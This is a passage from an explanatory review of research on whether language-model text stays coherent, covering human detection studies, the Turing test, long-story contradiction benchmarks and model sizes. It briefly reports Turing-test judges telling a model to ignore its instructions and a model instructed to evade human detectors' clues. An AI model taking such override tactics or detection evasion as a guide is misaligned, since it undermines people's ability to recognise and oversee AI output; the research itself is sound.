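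The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself less than most of the larger models, apparently because its text made so little sense that it rarely stated anything clearly enough to contradict. Readers can notice that a text lacks global coherence only once it has some local coherence. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, but at greater length. It might rephrase one thought about productivity for several sentences, whereas the smallest GPT-2 would write "starting to start".

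These comparisons used the same nucleus sampling for every model, but changing the sampling method had a very large effect. GPT-3's text had more marked errors with greedy decoding than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's had with nucleus sampling. Adding a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time it appears, reduced errors to about the level of human text.

That apparent tie was misleading. One of the researchers checked 160 of the marked errors and judged that about 48 percent of those in GPT-3's best text were real, compared with 9 percent in the human articles. If the workers marked similar numbers of errors in both, GPT-3 made about five times as many real ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because it relies on one person's judgement, but the gap is wide.

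Even trained readers often miss contradictions. In groups of ten, each reader marked on average only 9 percent of the text that the other nine had collectively marked as contradictory, compared with 35 percent for repetition. Some of those marks were probably mistaken, so readers may catch a larger share of the real contradictions. Contradictions are probably harder to notice than repeated phrases, which are visible on the page, because the reader has to remember an earlier statement.

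### Why chance is a dead end

In a quiz with equal numbers of human and machine texts, accuracy is 50 percent plus half the difference between the share of machine texts that readers call machine-written and the share of human texts that they call machine-written. That difference was about 52 percentage points for the smallest GPT-3 model and about 4 for the largest.

Once readers' accuracy is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, the test can hardly detect further improvement. Suppose that 40 percent of a model's articles contradict themselves, that readers notice the contradiction in one in ten of those articles, and that they otherwise guess. They will call 52 percent of the model's articles and 50 percent of the human ones machine-written, so their accuracy will be 51 percent. With a model that never contradicted itself, accuracy would be 50 percent. The second model is far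 more coherent, but the one-point difference is smaller than the margin of error in the GPT-3 experiment.

Accuracy can also fall below 50 percent, which means that readers notice a difference but misinterpret it. Brown and colleagues noted that this could happen if a model consistently wrote more impressive articles than people did.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ArguGPT*, showed 43 English teachers in China argumentative essays by language learners and by several OpenAI models. The teachers judged who had written an essay correctly 61.6 percent of the time in the first round of ten essays, and 67.7 percent in the second, after seeing the answers and writing down what they had noticed. They recognised only 37 percent of the essays by the largest GPT-2 as machine-written, but 66 percent of those by text-davinci-003 and 63 percent of those by gpt-3.5-turbo, two much newer models. GPT-2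 was not the best writer of the three, so a low detection rate is not a reliable sign of good writing.

The teachers were used to student essays with spelling mistakes and clumsy arguments, so they mistook GPT-2's weak essays for student work and recognized the newer models by their flawless grammar. The researchers' filters also helped GPT-2, keeping only the 563 of its 4,573 attempts that were long enough and sufficiently different from one another. Detection depends on the human writing used for comparison, so a model could become easier to detect by writing more coherently than the people it is compared with.

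### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed a conversational version of this comparison in 1950. In the usual form of his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such tests of up to five minutes with 284 students and online workers. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge they were human, while others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old interested in internet culture.

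| System | Judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona was the first system to pass a standard three-party Turing test, and judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people. The persona raised the rate at which judges picked GPT-4.5 by 37 percentage points. The model was the same with and without the persona, so the increase can't come from its size or its ability to keep a long text consistent.

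The instructions told the model to skip full stops, use some slang, not claim to know much about the world, and usually reply in fewer than five words. Half of the games had eight messages or fewer. Such short exchanges test fluency and local coherence, because each reply has to fit the conversation, but they leave little room for a contradiction to develop.

Judges mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, and the most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were comparing each reply with their idea of how a chatbot behaves, so a program could benefit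 from behaving differently.

### Ordinary readers and small models

By 2026, ordinary readers could no longer rank models by size from their impressions of the text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people in a web study. The machine texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and Gemma and Mistral with 7 billion each. Participants moved a slider from 0 for "certainly machine" to 100 for "certainly human". Every model's average was between 44 and 55, and the differences were not statistically significant. In 2020, people still had a 60 percent success rate in detecting text from the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, so models of about that size seem to have become harder to recognise, though the two studies used different texts and questions.

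The study is weaker evidence that people can't distinguish machine text from human text. About 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements were split similarly, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest difference. An average near 50 also doesn't mean that readers guessed correctly half the time, since they could all have been unsure or been confident in opposite directions. The paper also says that each participant rated at least five fragments, which would require at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the reported total. All six models were old by April 2026, so the result doesn't describe the best systems of that year.

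### Readers who recognise AI text

Some people do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to judge magazine and newspaper articles of up to 1,000 words, pairing each human article with a machine-written one of the same title. Four readers who never used language models for writing called 57 percent of the GPT-4o articles machine-written, but also about 52 percent of the human ones. Their accuracy was about 52 percent, and their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

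Without training or feedback, five readers who often used such models for writing or editing identified 93 percent of the same machine articles and mistook only 3 percent of the human articles for machine text. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which included some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. Paraphrasing the articles didn't fool them. When o1-pro was given a guide to the readers' clues and told to avoid them, only one reader was fooled, but that reader missed every machine article. That reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

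The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed repeated lists of three. One of them looked at names, and 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Some clues were less superficial, such as quotations that all sounded alike or a lack of original ideas. But factual accuracy was not an important clue, and most of the others have little to do with coherence, because an article with consistent facts and a consistent argument can still overuse certain words and names.

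The non-experts also looked at style, but they mistakenly treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine and expected people to write more grammatically than models do. Some of Clark and colleagues' participants had made the same mistake about grammar four years earlier.

The expert and lay results are therefore compatible, because machine text still differed from human text, but only people who had learned the differences could use them to tell the two apart. Russell and colleagues found their first expert by chance in a group of five and then recruited four people with similar experience, so their study shows that such readers exist but does not measure how common they are.

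Knowing the subject of a text helps much less. In one study covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 review of research on recognising AI content, 63 university lecturers correctly labelled 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI advice from that of experts. Jones and Bergen found that judges who often used chatbots were not consistently better at the Turing test either, perhaps because a few very short messages contain little of the vocabulary and structure that Russell's experts relied on.

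Leading AI models have become good at detecting AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (1 December 2026) reports that they identify it about as well as Pangram, the best automatic detector in Russell and colleagues' tests. From a single short story, news article or opinion piece, they can often name the company whose model wrote it, although they have more trouble when the text comes from an open-weight model. Text that ordinary readers can't tell from human writing can evidently still have features typical of a particular company's models.

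## Does coherence last over long texts?

When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, it acknowledged that the model sometimes repeated points in different words, contradicted itself, or inserted unrelated paragraphs, and that it began to lose coherence in sufficiently long passages. Readers could barely distinguish its 500-word articles from real ones, but a 100,000-word novel is 200 times as long. OpenAI also warned that making models larger might eventually stop helping, because training gives every token equal weight regardless of its importance.

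### Measuring the order of sections

In *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) measured a long text's structure separately from its wording. They used Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, which have recognisable kinds of section. A classifier trained on real articles labels each section of a generated article with a type, such as "early life" or "career", which reduces the article to a list of labels. They calculated the probability of this list from how often each type follows another in real articles. Their metric, latent perplexity, applies the usual perplexity formula to these probabilities instead of word probabilities.

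Suppose that half of all biographies open with "early life", that "career" follows "early life" half the time, and that "personal life" follows "career" a quarter of the time. An article with those three sections in that order has a probability of 1/16 and a latent perplexity of 2.5, the cube root of 16. Now suppose an article has two "early life" sections and then "career", and that one "early life" section follows another once in 64 cases. Its probability is 1/256 and its latent perplexity is 6.3, even if every sentence is flawless. Articles from a good model should have a latent perplexity close to that of real articles.

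Deng and colleagues first tried an artificial language in which each text had 50 segments. Each segment belonged to one of 256 types, with fixed odds for which type came next. A Transformer trained on 51,200 of these texts learned to predict the next symbol well, reaching a perplexity of 2.28 when the best possible value was 1.99. It learned the order of the segments much less well, and its texts had a latent perplexity of 64.8, compared with 44.3 for the real texts.

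They then fine-tuned the four GPT-2 models on Wikipedia, once with section headings in the training articles and once without, and removed any headings from the output before scoring it.

| Model | Perplexity, no headings | Latent perplexity, no headings | Latent perplexity, with headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 15.84 | 5.47 | 4.67 |
| 355M | 13.32 | 5.58 | 4.79 |
| 774M | 12.52 | 5.75 | 4.90 |
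| 1.5B | 11.99 | 5.56 | 4.75 |
| Real articles | – | 4.80 | 4.80 |

Without headings, ordinary perplexity fell by about a quarter from the smallest model to the largest, but latent perplexity didn't improve and stayed well above that of real articles. The smallest model tended to write several sections on the same subject. With headings, even the smallest model matched real articles on latent perplexity, so larger models had almost no room to improve.

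The headings made little difference to ordinary perplexity. On medical papers, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 11.4 with them and 11.5 without. But when people judged whether the order of sections made sense, its papers averaged 0.88 with headings and 0.71 without, compared with 0.87 for real papers. Stating what a section is about before writing it seems to have helped the model more than extra parameters did.

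The experiment shows that perplexity can fall substantially without any gain in structure, but it is weak evidence about current models. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and none could process more than 1,024 tokens. Deng and colleagues also used pure sampling, which tends to make text less coherent. And latent perplexity covers only the order of topics, so a biography could get an excellent score even if the events in it happened in an impossible order.

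### Recognising coherence

A model that writes coherently may still be bad at judging whether a text is coherent. Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023) tested this in *COHESENTIA* with 500 short stories, averaging about 150 tokens, written by three versions of GPT-3. They corrected the grammar and punctuation so that raters would judge only coherence. The raters scored each story once as a whole and once after going through it sentence by sentence, giving a reason whenever a sentence didn't fit. Reading sentence by sentence raised their agreement from 0.66 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

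Maimon and Tsarfaty then trained several language models to predict the scores on a five-point scale. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, and GPT-3 did no better than the others, although it had written the stories. But the test set had only about 50 stories, too few to reveal a modest benefit of size.

Maimon and Tsarfaty also tested GPT-3.5 without training it for the task. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 23 to 24 percent for grading whole stories and 72 percent for deciding whether a sentence was coherent with those before it. They concluded that it could assess sentences but struggled with longer contexts. The gap is partly due to a story having five possible grades and a sentence only two.

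Newer evidence suggests that size does help models recognise incoherence. To compute their coherence metric, CHORD, Liu and colleagues put each passage into a prompt that asks a language model for the passage's meaning in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. They then take the list of numbers that represents the end of the prompt inside the model, and compare the lists for machine-written passages with those for human-written ones.

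When a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters processed the passages, inserted contradictions moved CHORD by 84 units and harmless paraphrases moved it by 6. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 27 and 11. Gemma 2 models of the same two sizes showed a similar difference. Smaller models could detect shuffled words and repeated sentences, but detecting contradictions and reversed causes required a larger model. A 2-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the 27-billion one came close to matching it, with 73 units for contradictions and 4 for paraphrases, so a small model can have this ability even if ordinary training doesn't produce it.

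These results don't directly contradict Maimon and Tsarfaty's. CHORD compares hundreds of passages at once, so it can detect a signal too weak for grading a single story.

Liu and colleagues also used CHORD to compare two sizes of GPT-2 on 512-token texts. The 774M model was closer to human writing than the 355M model, with a distance of 0.20 compared with 0.28, but still far from the 0.002 for a fresh sample of human text. With the smallest version of CHORD, the two models scored about the same.

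On the GPT-2 texts from Pillutla and colleagues' study, CHORD's ranking correlated at 0.98 with readers' judgements of which texts made sense. MAUVE had matched those judgements well in the original study, but its correlation in this one was −0.19. Liu and colleagues link this to MAUVE's sensitivity to text length.

### Larger models and longer outputs

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models cope with tasks that require thousands of tokens of output. It gives 23 models seven tasks, each in versions calling for about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The tasks include writing a biography that covers a list of facts, answering questions in a sales report and putting shuffled paragraphs in order. The researchers prepared the correct answers along with each task so they could check specific points instead of relying on an overall impression. The table shows average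 scores out of 100 for four models from one family and for DeepSeek-R1, the best model in the test.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Fall from 1,000 to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 30.6 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 21.3 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.1 | 33.8 | 27.2 | 24.6 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 47.6 | 43.0 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.7 | 48.7 | 41.0 | 34.3 | 34% |
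| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 34% |

Larger models did better at every length, but all five lost about a third of their score between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. The 72-billion-parameter model scored lower at 8,000 tokens than the 7-billion-parameter model did at 1,000. The longer versions also required the models to include more facts and analyse more records, so length wasn't the only cause of the decline.

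Most of these tasks test accuracy and completeness more than coherence. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,400 outputs from a 32-billion-parameter model. In about 30 percent of the failures they found, the model followed the easy instructions and ignored the harder ones. In another 17 percent, it never finished its preliminary reasoning. Invented facts made up 2 percent of the failures and loops 1 percent.

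Stories test consistency more directly. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then had OpenAI's o4-mini search the stories for contradictions and quote the conflicting passages. The paper reported 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Size made no clear difference among the open models. The rate was 0.54 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, 0.56 for the 235-billion-parameter version and 0.54 for Ring-1T, which has about a trillion parameters. But the 235-billion version uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 32-billion model, which uses all of them. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit of size.

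Contradictions were most common in factual details and timelines, and they tended to occur around the middle of a story and where the model was less certain of the next token. Their number grew roughly in proportion to a story's length, which is consistent with a steady error rate and doesn't suggest that each error makes the next more likely. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models had fewer contradictions per 10,000 words in 12,000-word stories than in 3,000-word ones.

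### Context windows and early endings

A model can't stay consistent with text that it no longer has as input. GPT-2's context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. In a longer story, a sentence saying that a character had drowned would eventually fall outside the window. The model would then have no record of the death and could write him into a later scene as if he were alive. Some models now have windows of 256,000 or a million tokens, enough for a whole novel.

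A longer window makes earlier facts available but doesn't ensure that the model uses them. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models with million-token windows did better than the standard versions on outputs of up to 4,000 tokens but worse at 8,000. Deng and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-Neo, whose window was twice as long as GPT-2's. The smallest GPT-Neo had a higher latent perplexity than the smallest GPT-2 on all three of their datasets, though the two were also trained on different text.

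Many models stop writing long before they fill their context window. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same instructions five times. One task called for 100 sections and about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,198 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176. Some models stopped early with a polite closing remark, while others jumped from an early section to the last one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones write much more. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words per story in Li and colleagues' test.

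One likely cause of the early endings is that post-training includes few long answers. LongWriter-8B, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with extra training on long outputs, averaged 6,320 words on the 100-section task, while the standard version averaged 350. But the length of LongWriter-8B's output varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2,866 words, and much of the text was repetitive. A language model acting as judge scored its stories at 67 percent, compared with 82 percent for the standard version's much shorter ones.

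He and colleagues also got a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write more without additional training. Their method blocks the token that ends a text, along with phrases such as "I hope these", until the model reaches the last section. Once a section is long enough, it raises the probability of the next section's heading. The average length rose from 445 to 15,651 words, and the judge's rating stayed at 87 percent. The shorter texts evidently resulted from the model's tendency to stop early, not from its small size. The rating is only weak evidence that the 15,000-word texts were coherent, since models have difficulty judging long texts.

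### Plans and notes

Novelists often keep an outline and notes on their characters, and a program can give a language model the same help. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, built a system in which the model first writes an outline and then one chapter at a time. After each chapter it updates three sets of notes:

- the current situation of each character, including their location, goals, knowledge and possessions
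- past events that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later
- promises to the reader that the story has yet to keep, such as an unexplained clue

For the next chapter, the model receives the outline and the notes but none of the earlier chapters. If it needs to, it can search or reread the earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them. For the lighthouse story, the notes would record that Marta's brother is dead, so the model would receive this fact however long the story became.

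Wan and Chen compared this system with a simpler one that rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge to count contradictions. Judges miss many contradictions when they read a whole novel at once, so longer stories can seem more consistent than they are. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and count only the contradictions that appeared in those words. The table shows the number reported per 10,000 words.

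| Model and method | 10,000-word stories | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Contradictions became more frequent as the stories grew when the model used summaries, but with notes the rate was only slightly higher at 100,000 words than at 10,000. A summary can lose a detail that seems minor but matters ten chapters later, whereas an entry in the notes stays until the model changes it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the notes made no significant difference at 10,000 words, where a summary can still hold most of the important details.

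The notes and the ability to revisit earlier chapters both helped lower the rate. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the notes, and to 9.8 when the model kept its notes but couldn't search, reread or correct earlier chapters.

Planning and memory don't always help. DOME, an older system that stores a story's facts as a network of people and events, made about 3,500 calls to the model for each 10,000-word story. When DOME ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge flagged 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words in its stories and 9.3 in stories the same model wrote in a single call.

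### How far models get with a whole book

By late 2026, models could produce a novel-length text at very low cost. Wan and Chen's system used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate 100,000-word stories for about $1.32 each. In *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the South African romance author Coral Hart has produced nearly 400 books since February 2025 using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hart says she can now draft a whole book "in one sequence". Her account shows that such books can be finished and sold, but it doesn't test their consistency.

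Some models still can't reliably write a long text in one go. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in a single call, 74 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts came within 20 percent of that length, but only 21 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's did. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) prompted models chapter by chapter to get stories of 6,500 to 9,400 words, and dropped several that broke off, repeated themselves or switched languages.

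*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on plans reconstructed from public-domain books. It beat much larger frontier models on its developers' own tests of writing quality. But it followed its plan less closely as a book went on, and if the text ran long enough, the model began repeating itself and never recovered, even though its training had covered texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

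Human readers have rated machine-written books as coherent, but mostly after reading only extracts. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people read five passages from each of a set of generated books, which averaged 49,000 words, and rated their coherence above 4 out of 5. The raters agreed only weakly (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and people who read five passages will miss most contradictions between chapters.

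Wan and Chen's counts are better evidence on whole books. If the last chapters are typical, a rate of 7.2 per 10,000 words means roughly 70 to 80 contradictions in a 100,000-word novel, even with the notes. The true number is uncertain because the count depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna's single-call stories had 5.4 contradictions per 10,000 words when counted by Li and colleagues' method, about 50 times the rate found for GPT-5 with o4-mini as the judge. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the judges. Wan and Chen scored only machine-written stories, so it is unknown how many contradictions the same judge would find in a published novel by a person. Stronger models than the two they tested were available by December 2026 and may do better.

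## How large have models become, and how large do they need to be?

The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced in October 2026, has about 1,800 times as many but uses only 3 percent of them for each token. Models far smaller than GPT-2 can write coherent stories if the stories are simple and the models have learned nothing else. The size a model needs depends on what it has to write about and how its developers train it.

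### Published sizes

The table covers models whose developers have disclosed both their size and how much text they were trained on. PaLM comes from Google, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | about 10 billion (estimate) | about 6 |
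| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | all | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 860 |
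| MAI-Base-2 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 50 trillion | 625 |

Radford and colleagues gave the size of GPT-2's training text only as 40 gigabytes, which is roughly 10 billion tokens at about four characters per token. They didn't say how many times the model went through the text. The figure for MAI-Base-1 leaves out a later 3.55 trillion tokens, which Microsoft AI weighted more towards science, mathematics and code. The parameter counts for MAI-Base-2 appear in a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026).

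### Total and active parameters

The first six models in the table are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every prediction. Kimi K2 and the two MAI models are mixtures of experts. In some or all layers of a mixture of experts, the part that processes each position separately has many alternative versions, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

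MAI-Base-1 has 78 layers. Half are dense, and the other half have 512 experts each. In those layers, the router sends each token to 8 of the experts. A token uses 1.6 percent of the experts but 3.6 percent of the parameters, because it also passes through the dense layers, the vocabulary and the parts that mix information between positions.

Computation depends mainly on the number of active parameters, while the memory a model needs depends on the total number. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, MAI-Base-1 takes up about 1.9 terabytes and the largest GPT-2 takes up 3 gigabytes.

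MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion parameters in total and 34.7 billion active for each token, and neither number is directly comparable with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Using the total overstates the difference, since each prediction uses only a small share of the parameters. But the active count understates it, because the router can select a different set of experts for each token, and the model can store far more in all its experts than in any one set.

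Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) shows that idle parameters help, with diminishing returns. As the company added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, the loss kept falling. To reach the same loss, a design that used one expert in 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as one that used one in 48, while a design that used one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much. A fairer comparison with GPT-2 would use the size of the dense model that reaches the same loss, a measure that DeepMind researchers proposed in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). Calculating this size requires training dense models for comparison, and developers seldom publish the result.

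### From larger models to more text

OpenAI's largest model grew about 1,500-fold between the first GPT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. Models kept growing with Gopher and PaLM, but more slowly, and the amount of training text did not keep up.

This changed after Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that such models were too large for their training text. Two years later, Meta made its largest Llama 3.1 model a quarter smaller than PaLM but trained it on 20 times as many tokens. It used far more text relative to model size for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Meta said the best amount for a model of that size under the Chinchilla rule was about 200 billion tokens, but reported that the model was still improving at 75 times that amount.

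Developers train so far past the rule to reduce the compute needed to run their models. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as in training, running it has used more compute than training it. After that, halving the number of active parameters saves more compute than a smaller training run could. Microsoft AI gives this reason for training its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, while it tests new designs at 100 to 200.

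### Models of undisclosed size

OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 in March 2023, and several other leading developers keep their models' sizes secret. Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its speed and price. To write each token, a computer has to read all the active parameters from memory, so a company can't sell fast, cheap output from a model with too many of them.

From this kind of evidence, Erdil estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports Epoch AI's estimate of about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either number could easily be off by a factor of two. Erdil thought that both models were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4, and that leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then if the earlier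 growth had continued. The comparison with GPT-4 is less certain than the estimates because it relies on an unconfirmed figure for GPT-4's size. But leading models had plausibly shrunk, because Llama 3.1 405B matched the original GPT-4 on many tests and other developers had the same incentives as Meta to save on running costs.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far, without giving a parameter count. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service that July. In OpenAI's own comparison, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on creative tasks about 57 percent of the time. That is a small gain for the price, but preferences between short answers are weak evidence of how the models would compare over a whole book.

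*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, gives two reasons why the growth of initial training paused. Companies had too few processors for much larger runs, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into better results. It describes both reasons as temporary.

### Growth in 2026

Models with disclosed sizes grew again in 2026. MAI-Base-2 has 2.9 times the total parameters of MAI-Base-1, 2.3 times the active parameters and 1.7 times the training text. Training it took an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 operations (six times the active parameters times the training tokens), nearly four times as many as MAI-Base-1. Llama 3.1 405B has only a seventh as many total parameters as MAI-Base-2 but took more operations to train, about 3.8 × 10^25, because it uses all its parameters for every token.

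MAI-Base-2 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on 167 times as much text, but it uses fewer than half as many parameters to process each token. In the six years between the two models, developers used most of their additional compute to train on more text rather than to do more calculation per word.

Whether models are still growing therefore depends on what one counts and where one starts. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Omdia, which found that frontier models' parameter counts had grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2021. From Gopher to MAI-Base-2, total parameters grew tenfold, or about 60 percent a year, while active parameters fell by 71 percent. But Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, already had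 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, and from that model to MAI-Base-2, total parameters grew only about 10 percent a year.

Training compute avoids these ambiguities. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold each year. From GPT-3 to MAI-Base-2, training compute only about doubled each year. Developers therefore probably published no figures for the largest training runs of 2026, and the table is a poor guide to the largest models.

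More compute doesn't always mean a better model either. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on tests of prediction, using a quarter of the training compute.

### How small can a coherent model be?

In *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li of Microsoft Research looked for the smallest model that could write coherent English. Text from models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that the variety of the training text caused this. A model trained on web pages has to learn about football results, legal notices and software as well as grammar and how one event leads to another.

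Eldan and Li therefore made a collection of text with the same grammar and kinds of reasoning but very little factual knowledge. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about two million short stories, using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. If asked only for a children's story, these models tend to produce much the same one each time. To vary the stories, Eldan and Li drew a noun, a verb and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 words and required each story to include all three. They also asked for randomly chosen features, such as dialogue, a plot twist or an unhappy ending.

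They then trained Transformers with between about 1 million and 80 million parameters on these stories, each for at most 30 hours on a single processor. To compare the models, they wrote about 50 story openings that broke off mid-sentence and had each model complete them. GPT-4 graded the completions as if a school pupil had written them, giving marks out of 10 for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening, and estimated the pupil's age.

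Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-2, wrote several paragraphs that were consistent and almost free of grammatical mistakes. As the models grew, grammar stopped improving first. Consistency with the opening required larger models and depended more on the number of layers than grammar did. The largest model scored nearly perfectly on both but was well behind GPT-4 on creativity.

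The marks deserve some caution. GPT-4 helped to write the training stories and then graded models that imitated them, so it may have favoured writing like its own. The stories are also only a few paragraphs long, which leaves little room for contradictions such as a dead character reappearing. And the small models can write only this kind of story. A model trained on no text about lighthouses, trams or the price of clocks couldn't write about Marta at all.

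In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) dispute the explanation for the TinyStories result, though not the result itself. They built datasets of generated text with the same structure but different reading levels. Small models trained on complex, adult prose became about as coherent as those trained on simple language, and did so earlier in training. The variety of short word sequences in a dataset predicted coherence better than reading level did. On this evidence, the childish vocabulary of TinyStories was not essential, and a small model can learn to write coherently from adult prose if the text repeats short word sequences often enough.

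That fits the poor results of the smallest GPT-2, which was trained on text covering a wide range of subjects. A narrow dataset wouldn't work for an assistant expected to discuss anything, so developers have had to find other ways to get better results from each parameter.

### Learning from a larger model

TinyStories is a loose form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described a more direct form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, as well as to predict the word that actually came next.

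Suppose a training text reads "She poured the tea into her cup". Ordinary training rewards the student only for giving a high probability to "cup". A teacher might give 80 percent to "cup", 12 percent to "mug" and almost nothing to "letter". By matching these numbers, the student learns from one sentence that "mug" would also have made sense. With ordinary training, it would need to see enough sentences about tea to learn this.

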